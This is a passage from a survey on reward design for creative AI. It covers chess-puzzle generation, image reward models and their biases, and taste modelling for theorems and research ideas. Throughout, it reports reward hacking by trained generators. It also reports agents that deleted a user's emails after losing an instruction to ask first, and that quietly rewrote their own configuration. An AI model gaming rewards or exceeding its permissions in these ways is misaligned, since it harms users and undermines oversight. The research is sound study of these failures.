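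A puzzle with a second solution fails, however well hidden the first one is. Pushing the counter-intuitiveness score far above 0.1 earns no extra reward, which removes one incentive to exploit the score's largest errors. But an excellent puzzle also earns no more than one that barely passes, so training favours whatever passes most easily.

### Failures and patches

After several hundred training steps, the average reward rose sharply towards 1, but the model was producing the same qualifying position again and again. Repetition was the easiest way to earn the reward, which scored each position separately and so didn't encourage variety. Later, the model produced mostly illegal positions. Feng and colleagues tried adding a bonus for unpredictable output. A small bonus didn't prevent the collapse, and a large one led to overcrowded boards and an average reward that never rose above zero.

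They then made variety a condition of the reward. A position had to differ by at least six edits from the earlier puzzles it was compared with, and it could not be too predictable to the model. The model got around the distance rule by changing pieces irrelevant to the solution, producing different-looking boards with the same tactic. They next required the solutions to differ as well, though the final version compared only the first moves.

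The model also raised its reward by adding extra queens or knights, until more than 30 percent of its positions had more of some piece than a player starts with. Giving such positions no reward cut the share to about 5 percent. A KL penalty and a supply of 100,000 good Lichess puzzles also kept the model closer to ordinary chess.

Some positions exploited the chess program by letting the losing side give a series of meaningless checks, which complicated the position for the program without making the idea any deeper for a person. This undermines the assumption behind the score, that a move which a shallow search misses will surprise a human player. Feng and colleagues credit the variety and realism rules with reducing reward hacking in general, but neither rule can distinguish a meaningless check from a good one. Deciding that a check is pointless is harder than counting queens because it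 takes some of the chess judgement that the score was meant to replace.

With these patches, the share of generated positions that passed both tests rose from 0.22 percent to 2.5 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for Lichess puzzles. Most of the gain came from counter-intuitiveness, while the share of positions with a unique solution stayed at around 20 percent. Training had rewarded the same tests that were used to measure the improvement, so human players were needed to judge whether the puzzles were good.

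### What the experts thought

Eight strong players, with Lichess ratings between 2000 and 2400, scored ten puzzles from each of four sources from 0 to 3. The booklet in the table is a collection of the system's puzzles selected by people.

| Source | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Trained model, selected automatically | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.28 |
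| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 | 2.74 |
| Booklet, selected by people | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 | 2.59 |

The booklet scored 0.09 higher than the book puzzles in creativity, but with standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.39, that difference is too small to mean much at these sample sizes. The book puzzles also had to pass the system's own tests, so the comparison excluded any classic puzzle that failed them.

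The automatically selected puzzles scored 0.40 higher on creativity than the Lichess ones, although the researchers used the same score to pick the best of a million from each source. This suggests that reinforcement learning, and not just selection, contributed to the higher creativity. But these puzzles were the least realistic of the four groups, despite the rules meant to keep them natural.

Human selection added nearly as much again, 0.38 points, though the booklet also drew on other generators. To make the booklet, Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues (2025, *Evaluating In Silico Creativity*) ranked about 4 million generated positions by reward, sorted them by aesthetic theme, and looked through the top 50 for each theme. Three well-known chess authors who reviewed the booklet were generally positive but found some positions trivial or unrealistic. In the one puzzle that all three admired,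 White gives up both rooks to make time for a long, quiet queen move into the corner.

Feng and colleagues left beauty out of the reward and instead filtered the generated puzzles with programs that detect themes such as a sacrifice or an underpromotion (turning a pawn into something less than a queen). This was probably wise. The detector for "attacking withdrawals", in which a piece retreats in order to attack, flagged a rook that had stepped back only to prevent checkmate. They tightened the rule several times but found no way to measure whether a retreat was central to the puzzle or incidental. If the detector had been part of the reward, training could have filled the output with pointless retreats, whereas a mistake in a filter wastes only a few seconds of a reviewer's time.

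### Puzzles on request

The 2025 system's puzzles didn't have to match a user's request. Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026) added that requirement in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*. Their model starts from a blank board and fills in the squares in any order, so a user can specify themes, place some of the pieces or choose the winning move.

Their reward keeps the thresholds for most requirements but grades counter-intuitiveness:

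$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + 20\,r_{\text{cnt}} & \text{if the position is legal and passes every filter,}\\ 0 & \text{if it is legal but fails a filter,}\\ -2 & \text{if it is illegal.}\end{cases}$$

The filters check for a unique solution, variety, normal numbers of pieces, and the requested themes and move. An alternative run left out the check for the requested move and the fixed reward for passing the filters. Its reward was $10\,r_{\text{cnt}}$, or 0 if that was negative.

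| Version | Unique solution and requested themes | Unique and counter-intuitive |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.37% | 0.41% |
| Main run | 42.32% | 0.23% |
| Alternative run | 16.40% | 0.85% |

The main run nearly doubled the share of puzzles that met the request but made counter-intuitive ones rarer. The alternative run did the opposite. The reward formulas may explain the difference. In the main run, puzzles with a unique solution and the right themes had an average counter-intuitiveness score of only about 0.0085, so a typical success earned 1 point for passing the filters and about 0.17 for being counter-intuitive. The model could therefore gain far more by passing the filters more often than by making the passing puzzles more counter-intuitive. In the alternative run, an obvious puzzle earned almost nothing even if it passed every filter. The runs also differed in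 other settings, so this explanation isn't proven. The alternative run later collapsed into repetitive output.

Gates stop a high surprise score from compensating for a failed request, but the developer still has to decide how much to reward a bare pass relative to a good one.

Selkee and colleagues also address a drawback of the original threshold. Three checkmate patterns, Anastasia's mate, the hook mate and the double bishop mate, had vanished from the 2025 system's output because no training example of them reached 0.1. The newer system compares each puzzle with others made for the same themes, so a checkmate in one move is judged against other checkmates in one move. Such puzzles survived, although they are almost never counter-intuitive. This applies Walton's point that a work should be judged within its category.

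### A reward for attractive faces

The same choices arise in image generation, where the requirements are harder to test. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained with three layers of reward. The first measures how well the image matches the prompt, regardless of beauty. It checks for the right objects in the right numbers, then for their attributes, positions and actions, and an image that fails the most important checks can't score highly on this reward. The second covers composition, lighting and texture. The third applies to portraits. It rewards attractive faces and realistic skin and hair, and penalises faults such as the wrong number of fingers.

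Although the design puts the prompt first, the final step is a weighted sum. For each reward $R_k$, training subtracts the average $\mu_k$ for images made from the same prompt, divides by their spread $\sigma_k$, and applies a weight $w_k$:

$$A = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{R_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

This prevents a reward from dominating just because its numbers are larger, but it lets beauty make up for a failure to follow the prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for a woman with a red umbrella and one image leaves out the umbrella. That image scores 1.5 spreads below average on matching the prompt, 2 above on aesthetics and 1 above on the portrait reward. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the total is $-0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.3$. Because the total is positive, training would make such images more likely. These weights are invented, but Xu and colleagues give the portrait reward more weight for portraits.

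The portrait reward also combines a requirement with a matter of taste. Almost everyone who asks for a portrait wants hands with five fingers, but someone illustrating a story about a tired night nurse may want an ordinary face rather than an attractive one. In a combined score, an attractive face can make up for a bad hand, and an ordinary face lowers the score even when the user wants one. A safer reward would make correct anatomy a threshold and reward attractiveness only when the request calls for it.

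Training improved every category of the team's benchmark. The overall score rose from 55.23 to 57.84 out of 100, and the score for matching the prompt rose from 57.64 to 59.28, so using a summed reward did not worsen prompt matching on average. In a public contest where users vote between anonymous images, the model's rating rose by 78 points, which corresponds to winning about 61 percent of votes against its earlier version. None of these figures isolates the effect of the portrait reward. When the researchers trained on all 40 steps of image generation, reward hacking appeared and the pictures got worse within a few iterations. Training on a selection of mostly early steps, which determine the overall layout, slowed the reward hacking.

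Xu and colleagues trained their scorers on ratings from 1 to 5 instead of comparisons, because the resulting images looked better. Ratings also work better with thresholds, since a fixed threshold on scores learned from comparisons could be strict for one prompt and lax for another.

### Improving every score at once

Another approach is to look for changes that improve all the scores together, which avoids the trade-off for as long as possible. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how image scores conflict in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*. When they trained a generator on CLIP's match score alone, that score rose by 7.3 percent in 400 steps, while two scores meant to predict human preference fell by 2.8 and 4.4 percent.

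They argue that reward hacking arises because the usual methods pursue the same target for every prompt, although some prompts allow much higher scores than others. In the loss they criticise, the target is a constant from which the weighted rewards are subtracted. A constant doesn't affect the direction of training, so changing it wouldn't help. The problem is that the loss has no stopping point. Training keeps raising the score of a simple picture, such as one of a stone, after the picture is as good as it can get, and the remaining gains come from the scorer's errors.

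Their method gives each prompt its own target:

1. The generator makes 50 images for the prompt, and the program finds their Pareto front.
2. During training, the program looks for new images that the front dominates and matches them with points on the front at the lowest total distance. This kind of matching is called optimal transport.
3. Training moves the images' scores towards those points.
4. At intervals, a vision-language model looks for early signs of reward hacking. If it finds any, the program drops the scorer responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator.
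5. Once only the more reliable scorers remain, the program updates the front with better images found during training.

Average scores can hide a loss on one measure behind a gain on another, so Ba and colleagues counted the images that beat the original generator's on every score. On the two scorers that best predicted human choices, 47.98 percent of their method's images did so, compared with 36.15 percent for the best alternative. On all four scorers, the figures were 17.10 and 13.73 percent. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, 25 percent of images would win on two scorers and about 6 percent on all four. Even a method designed to improve the scores jointly therefore failed to improve all four for most images. On CLIP's match score alone, fewer than half of its images beat the original generator's.

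Ten annotators compared images for prompt fidelity and visual appeal and preferred the new method's images in 61 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the alternative. That is good evidence for the method as a whole, but it doesn't show that a Pareto front can enforce a requirement. The paper's definition admits only images of acceptable quality to the front, so the method needs something like a threshold before the comparison starts.

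### Safety limits in open-ended search

With images and chess puzzles, a failed requirement usually wastes somebody's time. A search for new molecules or new computer programs could find something dangerous. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, express the requirement to avoid harm as a threshold. Let $h(A)$ be the harm that a find $A$ would do, and $M_t$ the observer's model of the search at time $t$. The find is acceptable if its expected harm is low enough:

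$$\mathbb{E}[h(A) \mid M_t] \le \epsilon.$$

An open-ended search is supposed to produce things that the observer can't predict, so passing the test today is little evidence of what the search will find next month. Sheth and colleagues therefore argue that safety has to be checked continually. The measures they propose for research include limits on where a search may explore, budgets for how complex its products may become, and rules that it must never break.

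A rule that leaves decisions to people is only as reliable as the place where it is stored. Sheth and colleagues describe an AI agent, built with the software OpenClaw, that had been instructed to ask its user before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software shortened the record and dropped that instruction. The agent began deleting the user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. In another reported case, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed for two weeks. Neither agent was a full open-ended search, but both cases suggest that such rules should be kept where the agent can't lose or change them. For example, an email program that requires the user's confirmation before deleting messages would enforce the rule even if the agent lost the instruction.

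Strict limits also discard valuable discoveries, because a checker finds it hardest to judge the unfamiliar things that the search exists to find. Suppose a search produces 1,000 unfamiliar candidates, of which 10 are harmful and 20 are valuable discoveries. A cautious checker catches 99 percent of the harmful ones but also rejects 30 percent of the harmless ones. On average, it lets through 0.1 harmful candidates and rejects 6 of the 20 discoveries. This tradeoff is well worth making if the harmful candidates are dangerous viruses, but if they are unrealistic chess positions, losing the discoveries does more harm than letting the positions through.

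Feng and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, writing that inventing entirely new kinds of chess puzzle means going beyond realistic positions, even though experts generally prefer realistic ones. They suggest using evolutionary search to do this, since making more and larger random changes to a board leads to stranger positions. Their ban on surplus pieces also rules out some legal positions, because a pawn that reaches the far side of the board can become a second queen.

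Realism and the user's request are requirements for the final result, so a program can check them at the end of the search and keep candidates that fail in the archive as starting points. For example, the image of a dish that led to Picbreeder's skull would have failed any request for a skull. But if making or running a candidate can do damage, as with a virus or malicious code, the program has to check for harm before it does either. Rejecting the candidate then also means losing whatever might have descended from it.

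Some candidates will be too unfamiliar for a checker to judge. Scoring them 0 discards possible discoveries, and letting them through makes the limit meaningless. The program can instead hold them, without running them or building on them, until a person decides. This works only if there are few enough for someone to examine each one properly.

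## Shared taste, personal taste and whose judgement is encoded

When a program holds back an unfamiliar candidate until a person decides, the outcome depends on which person it asks. Two people can examine the same picture carefully and still disagree about it. Shared taste is the part of such judgements that a group's members have in common, and personal taste is the part in which one member differs from the rest. A reward function fitted to many people's judgements captures mainly their shared taste, so it works poorly for a user whose taste is far from the group's.

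### Taste as a set of weights

*What makes a theorem interesting?*, which Silvère Gangloff of the University of Ostrava released in November 2026, measures both parts for mathematics. Gangloff didn't ask mathematicians for ratings, but looked at which theorems they single out. An evaluator is any person or group that does this, such as the people who document a library of proofs. Each evaluator $c$ gives theorem $x$ the value

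$$I_c(x) = \sum_k w_{c,k}\,\varphi_k(x),$$

where $\varphi_k(x)$ is a measurable feature of the theorem and the weight $w_{c,k}$ is how much the evaluator cares about it. Shared taste is the average of the evaluators' weights, and each evaluator's own taste is the deviation from that average:

$$w_0 = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c} w_c, \qquad \delta_c = w_c - w_0.$$

For example, if one evaluator gives depth a weight of 0.8 and novelty 0.6, and another does the reverse, the shared weights are both 0.7. The first evaluator's deviation is +0.1 for depth and −0.1 for novelty.

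The main data come from Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics with about 237,000 hand-written theorems. Three groups evaluate its theorems. Contributors list each file's main results in its documentation (3,205 theorems), curators maintain four lists of important results, and the wider community gives some theorems names (1,684). The three selections barely overlap. Gangloff described each theorem by 15 features that are known as soon as someone has proved it, including the length of the statement, the length of the proof relative to the statement, and the longest chain of earlier results the proof depends on.

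The study measures success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a theorem an evaluator singled out above one from the same subfield that the evaluator didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Score used to rank the theorems | Documentation | Curated lists | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
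| AI judge that reads the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All features, shared weights | 0.758 | 0.829 | 0.822 |
| All features, evaluator's own weights | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| All features and the AI judge | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

Adding information about how often later proofs use a theorem changed these figures by at most 0.003. A search can therefore score a theorem as soon as it is proved, without waiting decades to see how often it is used.

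An AUROC of 0.78 is less impressive for a search that keeps only the top-ranked theorems, because the documentation lists only about 1.4 percent of Mathlib's theorems as main results. If the scores of listed and unlisted theorems were normally distributed with equal variance, about one in seven of the top-scoring 1 percent would be a listed main result. That is about ten times the rate expected by chance, but most of the theorems the search kept would still be unlisted.

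To find out how much evaluators have in common, Gangloff calculated the share of each evaluator's above-chance signal that survives when the shared weights replace the evaluator's own:

$$s_c = \frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_c(w_0) - 0.5}{\mathrm{AUROC}_c(w_c) - 0.5}.$$

This is $0.258/0.283 \approx 91$ percent for the documentation, 99 percent for the curated lists and 98 percent for names. These figures somewhat overstate how well the shared weights work, because each evaluator's own choices helped to set those weights. Gangloff also used weights learned from one evaluator to predict another. By the same formula, this keeps between 73 and 95 percent of the signal, which is still strong agreement.

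Subfields showed no detectable taste of their own. Weights fitted to a single subfield, such as algebra, rely on fewer examples and on average predicted slightly worse than pooled weights. To test for personal taste, Gangloff recorded which results about 500 prolific authors chose to state in their introductions, then estimated each author's deviation twice, from separate halves of their papers. The two estimates had an average correlation of 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for two random sets of papers from the same field. Personal taste is therefore real and stable, but including it improved AUROC by only 0.008.

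The study can only detect tastes that its features capture. If a mathematician loves proofs with an unexpected turn and no feature records such turns, that preference will look like noise.

### Where the shared weights fail

Gangloff applied Mathlib's shared weights to two other proof libraries, Metamath and HOL Light. On Metamath's list of 100 famous theorems, these weights did almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath itself (AUROC 0.769 against 0.778). For results with names that don't refer to a person, the AUROC was 0.416 in Metamath, worse than guessing, and 0.536 in HOL Light. In Metamath, most of these results are elementary laws, such as the commutative law, which have short proofs and depend on few other results. Mathematicians name these laws because they use them constantly, which is different from why they single out famous theorems.

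Close variants are a harder problem for a search, because a program that finds one theorem can easily produce a dozen slightly different versions. For 1,467 singled-out theorems, Gangloff had a language model write special cases, weaker versions and generalisations, and kept those that a prover could prove. With trivial variants removed, the features identified the real theorem in 62 percent of groups, compared with 26 percent by chance. But nearly all of that success came from how predictable the statement was from the preceding text in its file, which someone had written to lead up to the theorem. Without predictability, the features identified the real theorem in 33 percent of the full groups, which include trivial variants, compared with 21 percent by chance. Even this small advantage mostly reflected the way the language model writes variants. When a version of the score without predictability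 was trained without special cases and then tested on them, it ranked the real theorem higher in only 16 percent of pairs.

New definitions are even harder to score. Features known in advance reached an AUROC of only 0.609 for the main definitions in Mathlib, and weights learned on theorems did only slightly better than chance. People value a definition for what it later makes possible, so a search that invents concepts can't score them well when it invents them.

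The agreement may be only convention, because the people who write documentation, compile lists and name theorems have similar educations and learned the same famous results. Gangloff therefore calls their agreement intersubjective, and treats it as more objective the further it extends to other communities. Extending it to two more proof libraries helps, but those are also the work of trained, present-day mathematicians. A reward function fitted to their choices would predict well what they will single out next, but it would not reveal whether they all undervalue the same kind of result.

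### How one image score was made

Mathematicians share a long training, but the people behind the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a widely used image score, had much less in common with its eventual users. The predictor rates images from 1 to 10. Developers used it to choose training images for early versions of Stable Diffusion, and researchers still use it to judge generated pictures. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traces its history through code, data, a blog post and an unlisted video.

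Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher who founded the non-profit LAION, built the predictor alone. It is a small network that turns CLIP's representation of an image into a score. He chose the design by looking at the results, and counted each of three datasets once because that suited his "subjective taste".

| Dataset | Images | Average ratings per image | Who gave the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
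| AVA, from photography contests | 255,530 | 210 | Members of an English-language photography website |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1.5 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

In the second and third datasets, the typical image has only one rating, so the predictor learned one person's opinion as if it were the image's quality. In the second dataset, the 50 most active volunteers gave 87 percent of the ratings.

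The contest ratings have a different problem, because members judged each photograph as an entry on a set theme, and entries on themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. Training left out the theme, so a frightening picture that suited its contest counts as a worse picture. Walton's point about categories applies here, with the contest as the category. Training also averaged each photograph's votes, which discarded their spread, even though the AVA paper had found that photographs with widely spread votes were often unconventional.

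### Scores for 330,000 artworks

To see what the predictor had learned, Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 images from New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia. They focused on images that scored at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. Only 177 of the museum's images reached it.

| Museum department | Images scored | Images at 6.5 or above |
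|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 35 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 49 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 60 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 13 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 1 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 0 |
| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 |
| Ancient West Asian Art | 6,093 | 0 |

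Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor's scores reflect Western tastes. The zeros for Islamic, Egyptian and African art are consistent with that, as is the origin of the ratings. But Greek and Roman art also got a zero, and European sculpture and decorative arts got close to zero, although both are central to the Western tradition, while 60 Japanese woodblock prints reached the threshold. Much of the pattern could therefore arise because the predictor scores flat pictures higher than photographs of vases, statues and jewellery, which Taylor and colleagues mention as a partial explanation. Comparing paintings with paintings, such as Persian miniatures with European portraits, would help to separate the two explanations.

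WikiArt provides a cleaner comparison because its images are mostly Western paintings. The predictor favoured realism there, giving scores of 6.5 or more to 634 of 10,733 realist works and none of 4,968 abstract paintings. It gave scores that high to 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a painter of French street scenes, but to only 1 of 762 by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí.

This ranking might suit a collector who likes street scenes. It becomes harmful when a developer uses it to filter training data for an image generator meant for everyone, because a generator trained on few abstract pictures will have trouble making good ones.

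### Altered faces

Taylor and colleagues also found that images with captions mentioning women were more likely than chance to pass the 6.5 threshold, while those with captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. Captions are weak evidence of what in the picture raised the score. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tested one possible cause by lightening or darkening only the skin in photographs of faces.

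The LAION predictor appeared to score darker skin higher in faces made by an image generator. Choosing the best of four candidates by its score made the selected skin tone darker by about one step on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. This shift disappeared with 210 photographs of real people. The predictor usually gave the unaltered photograph the highest score, and both lightening and darkening the skin lowered it. Altering the background by the same amount lowered the score about as much, so the predictor seems to penalise editing rather than a particular skin tone, which Xu calls a preference for fidelity.

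The finding agrees with the audit of artworks, since a scorer trained mainly on photographs would plausibly reward images that look like untouched photographs. It does not hold for image scorers in general. PickScore also gave lower scores to altered skin and backgrounds but rewarded strong blur, while ImageReward and HPSv2 did not consistently score the original higher.

Xu's test also can't rule out demographic bias, because it compares each person only with altered versions of the same photograph. Suppose the score of person $i$ after a change $\Delta$ is a starting score $a_i$ plus the effect of the change:

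$$s_i(\Delta) = a_i + h(\Delta), \qquad s_i(\Delta) - s_i(0) = h(\Delta) - h(0).$$

The starting score cancels out, so the test would not detect it if the predictor gave every member of some group two points less. Xu is careful about this and doesn't dispute the findings on captions or art. Xu also cites Abdel Magid and colleagues, who compared matched images of people from different groups. They report that two reward models ranked White subjects highest, and that after a generator had optimised for those models, a classifier labelled more than 80 percent of the Black subjects as White.

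### Asking for an ugly picture

A user can state a personal taste in the request, and a good reward function would then follow it. *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the ICML position paper that faulted HPSv3 for rejecting deliberate blur, tested this on image generators as well as scorers. It compared each generator's images for the 300 ordinary captions with its images for the deliberately ugly rewrites of those captions.

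The table measures conventional polish by HPSv3's score for each picture when paired with the ordinary caption. A generator that follows the prompt should score much lower when the user asks for an ugly picture.

| Generator | Additional training | Score for the ugly request | Change from the ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Probably some for aesthetics | 9.1 | −3.2 |
| DanceFlux | General aesthetics and match with the prompt | 12.8 | −1.1 |
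| PrefFlux | Complex prompts | 10.2 | −2.8 |
| Flux Krea | One team's own taste | 7.7 | −4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | None | 4.4 | −4.0 |
| Playground 2.5 | General aesthetics | 7.1 | −4.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 6.5 | −5.2 |
| The same | Complex prompts | 6.6 | −4.9 |
| The same | PickScore | 10.7 | −2.8 |
| Nano Banana | Google's closed model | 2.7 | −9.4 |

DanceFlux hardly changed its pictures when asked for ugly ones. In about 64 percent of cases, the picture it made for the ugly request fitted that request no better than its ordinary picture did. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 on PickScore almost halved the drop, but did not significantly reduce how often the model fitted the request at least slightly better than with its ordinary picture. Playground is an exception, probably because Stable Diffusion XL's ordinary pictures scored low to begin with.

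Flux Krea followed the ugly requests best in its family, even though its developers had trained it on their own preferences. Training on a particular taste may have done less harm than training on an average one, but Flux Krea also started from a rawer version of the model, which could also explain the result. Nano Banana is the most useful case because it shows that a generator can make polished pictures by default and still make ugly ones on request. Its ordinary pictures scored about 12.1, nearly the same as Flux Dev's, and its ugly ones scored far lower.

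The bias extends to emotions. Guo and colleagues made images of happy faces, edited them to look angry, fearful or sad, and tested how often scorers picked the face that matched a prompt describing the negative emotion. HPSv3 was right 19 percent of the time for anger, 32 percent for fear and 44 percent for sadness. BLIP, which was not trained on preferences, was right 96, 79 and 95 percent of the time. The same bias may help explain the low score that HPSv3 gives Munch's *The Scream*.

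### One standard or many

A single standard is practical because most people who ask for a picture of a dog want an attractive picture. Guo and colleagues accept general preference as a reasonable default. Pooled judgements are also more reliable than small separate sets, as the failure of separate weights for mathematical subfields showed. Outsiders could audit one public scorer far more easily than a million private ones.

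Some defenders of a single standard argue that blur, noise and dim light are technical faults, so a scorer should penalise them. Guo and colleagues reply that only lack of clarity might count as a fault, and that photographers often blur a picture on purpose to convey movement or feeling. This reply is convincing when the user has asked for the effect, but otherwise it is reasonable to score blur as a mistake.

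The case for many standards is strongest where tastes are opposed, because the option with the highest average rating may be nobody's favourite. Suppose half of a group rates stark pictures 9 and lush ones 2, the other half does the reverse, and everyone rates a bland mixture 6. The stark and lush pictures each average 5.5, so a search that maximises the average gives everyone the bland mixture. With two separate scores, each half would get a picture it rates 9. If each half rated the other's favourite 8 instead of 2, a single score would give everyone a picture they rate at most one point below their favourite. The theorem study suggests that mathematicians' tastes are closer to this second case, at least in what its features can measure. Nobody has separated shared from personal taste in the same way for pictures, and the result probably depends on the kind of picture.

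A scorer may also influence its users. If a generator keeps returning cheerful, tidy pictures to people who asked for something else, they may give up and change their requests. Guo and colleagues call this "reversed alignment" because the users adapt to the model. The researchers don't measure this effect, and users could also switch to a different generator.

The case for encoding many standards of taste needs the most care when it draws on art history. Li (2026), in *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, compares preference-trained generators with the Paris Salon of the 1860s, the official exhibition whose jury rejected painters who later became famous. Li argues that training on rewards suppresses the low-scoring work from which new movements start. That may be true, but most low-scoring work is bad, and a search that stopped penalising it would still need a way to find the few good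 pictures. Li proposes that people supply constraints instead of better rewards, which puts a person back in the loop but doesn't make the search better at recognising a new movement.

For a search that serves requests, the evidence favours a shared default that an explicit request can override. A search without requests has nothing to override the default, so it could instead run several scorers that encode different tastes and keep the results each one rates highest, much as quality-diversity search keeps the best picture in each cell. One group's dislike then couldn't remove another group's favourite.

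### Value capture

A single score may also change what people want, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. It happens to people whose values are rich and subtle, or becoming so. They encounter a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and it comes to dominate their practical reasoning. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) begins with a couple on a European holiday who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners because they hadn't reached the daily targets on their step counters. Grades, citation rates and likes on social media can have the same effect.

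Nguyen (2024) objects that captured people hand over part of governing themselves, which is continuing to decide exactly what they value. They get their values "off the rack", when those values should fit their own lives and communities. A talk abstract from Ohio State University, *Department Colloquium Professor C. Thi Nguyen*, adds that an outside institution has usually designed the number for its own purposes.

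Guo and colleagues describe the reduction of aesthetics to a reward score as a classic case. This seems wrong for the generator, which has no rich values for the score to displace during training. Its problem is ordinary misspecification or a Goodhart failure. The description fits people better, since a developer who wanted to make beautiful pictures may start working for a place on HPSv3's leaderboard, and a scientist may begin choosing projects by their predicted citations. The LAION predictor fits one part of the description well, because it spread Schuhmann's choices to developers who had never discussed them.

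The difference between value capture and a Goodhart failure matters to anyone who relies on people to correct a scorer. In a Goodhart failure, the score rises while people can still see that the pictures are getting worse. In value capture, people's judgement moves towards the score, so the two agree more and tests of the scorer look better. Retraining the scorer on those judgements would then reinforce its error.

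An experiment could test whether image scores have this effect on users, which is still an open question. Researchers could ask people to rank unfamiliar pictures, randomly assign them to use generators with different aesthetic training for several months, and then ask them to rank more pictures. If each group's rankings moved towards the scores used to train its own generator, that would be good evidence of capture, although people can also learn to like a style for better reasons.

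### A reward for one researcher

The opposite approach is to fit a reward to one person. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this for research ideas in *TIGER*. They collected 400 real research requests and generated five ideas for each. Two PhD researchers and three language models in the role of researchers each rated all 2,000 ideas. For each rater, Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model to predict the ratings, then used it to train an 8-billion-parameter idea generator.

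The table shows how often reward models put pairs of ideas in the order that each PhD researcher had given them.

| Whose order | Model trained on that person | Model trained on the other PhD researcher | Models trained on language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4–67.1% |
| PhD 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% | 45.8–62.0% |

A personal model beat a colleague's model by only 2 points for one researcher and 5 for the other. These leads may be slightly overstated, because Gu and colleagues used the same pairs to choose which version of each model to keep. By the theorem study's formula, with 50 percent as chance, a colleague's model captured about 93 percent of the personal model's signal for the first researcher and 82 percent for the second. Other researchers may agree less, since these are only two people and a pilot study with them took place in a single lab. The models trained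 on language models' ratings did much worse. This is a reason for caution about using an AI judge in place of a particular person, although those models also received different inputs.

A generator trained on one person's taste could learn to flatter it with confident wording or invented results. Gu and colleagues added two main safeguards. Before the reward model sees an idea, another model rewrites it in plain, modest language. A quality judge then rates the original from 0 to 4 on faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. With $q_d$ for these ratings, the reward is

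$$R = s_{\text{taste}} - \sum_{d=1}^{5}\frac{4-q_d}{4} - p_{\text{format}} - p_{\text{length}}.$$

An idea with a taste score of 1.5, quality ratings of 4, 3, 3, 2 and 4, and a length penalty of 0.5 gets a reward of $1.5 - 1 - 0.5 = 0$. Because the reward is a sum, a high taste score can still make up for dishonesty. The worst possible faithfulness rating subtracts only one point, while the PhD researchers' ratings span four points, from −2 to 2. Giving no reward to ideas with fabricated findings would be safer.

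Removing the quality judge nevertheless made the largest difference in tests with GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the three language models. Terra preferred the full system to a version without the quality judge in 69 of 76 comparisons, to a version without the personal reward in 51, and to a version without the rewriting in 45. General standards of good research therefore improved the output more for this rater than its personal taste did, though the quality judge also served to stop the generator from exploiting the personal reward.

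In a blind comparison with ideas from GPT-4.1 (2025), one PhD researcher chose their own generator's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other did so in 17 of 30. Random choices would give 19 or more about 10 percent of the time and 17 or more about 29 percent, so the evidence from people is weak. The three language models chose their own generators' ideas in 57 to 68 percent of 76 pairs. Each also chose its own generator's ideas over those from the generators trained for the other two models, which won at most 37 percent of the time. Gu and colleagues didn't run that second test with the PhD researchers, so it is unclear whether each would prefer their own generator's ideas to their colleague's, or whether both generators just learned to write better proposals.

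Training unusual taste into a generator may also have side effects. *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, a forum post, reports that training on unpopular aesthetic preferences made several language models misbehave more broadly. Using the personal reward only as a filter would avoid this risk, since the generator stays unchanged. But filtering appears to work less well, as Terra preferred the trained generator's idea to the best of eight from the untrained one in 60 of 76 pairs.

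### Confirming habits

A personal reward reflects what a researcher liked in the past. Suppose someone rates ideas for experiments slightly higher than ideas for theory. A generator that maximises the predicted rating may then propose only experiments, turning a mild preference into an absolute one. The researcher no longer sees theoretical ideas to rate, so new ratings can't reveal a change of mind. Gu and colleagues leave changing preferences for later work. Their reward has no term for variety, and they trained without a KL penalty.

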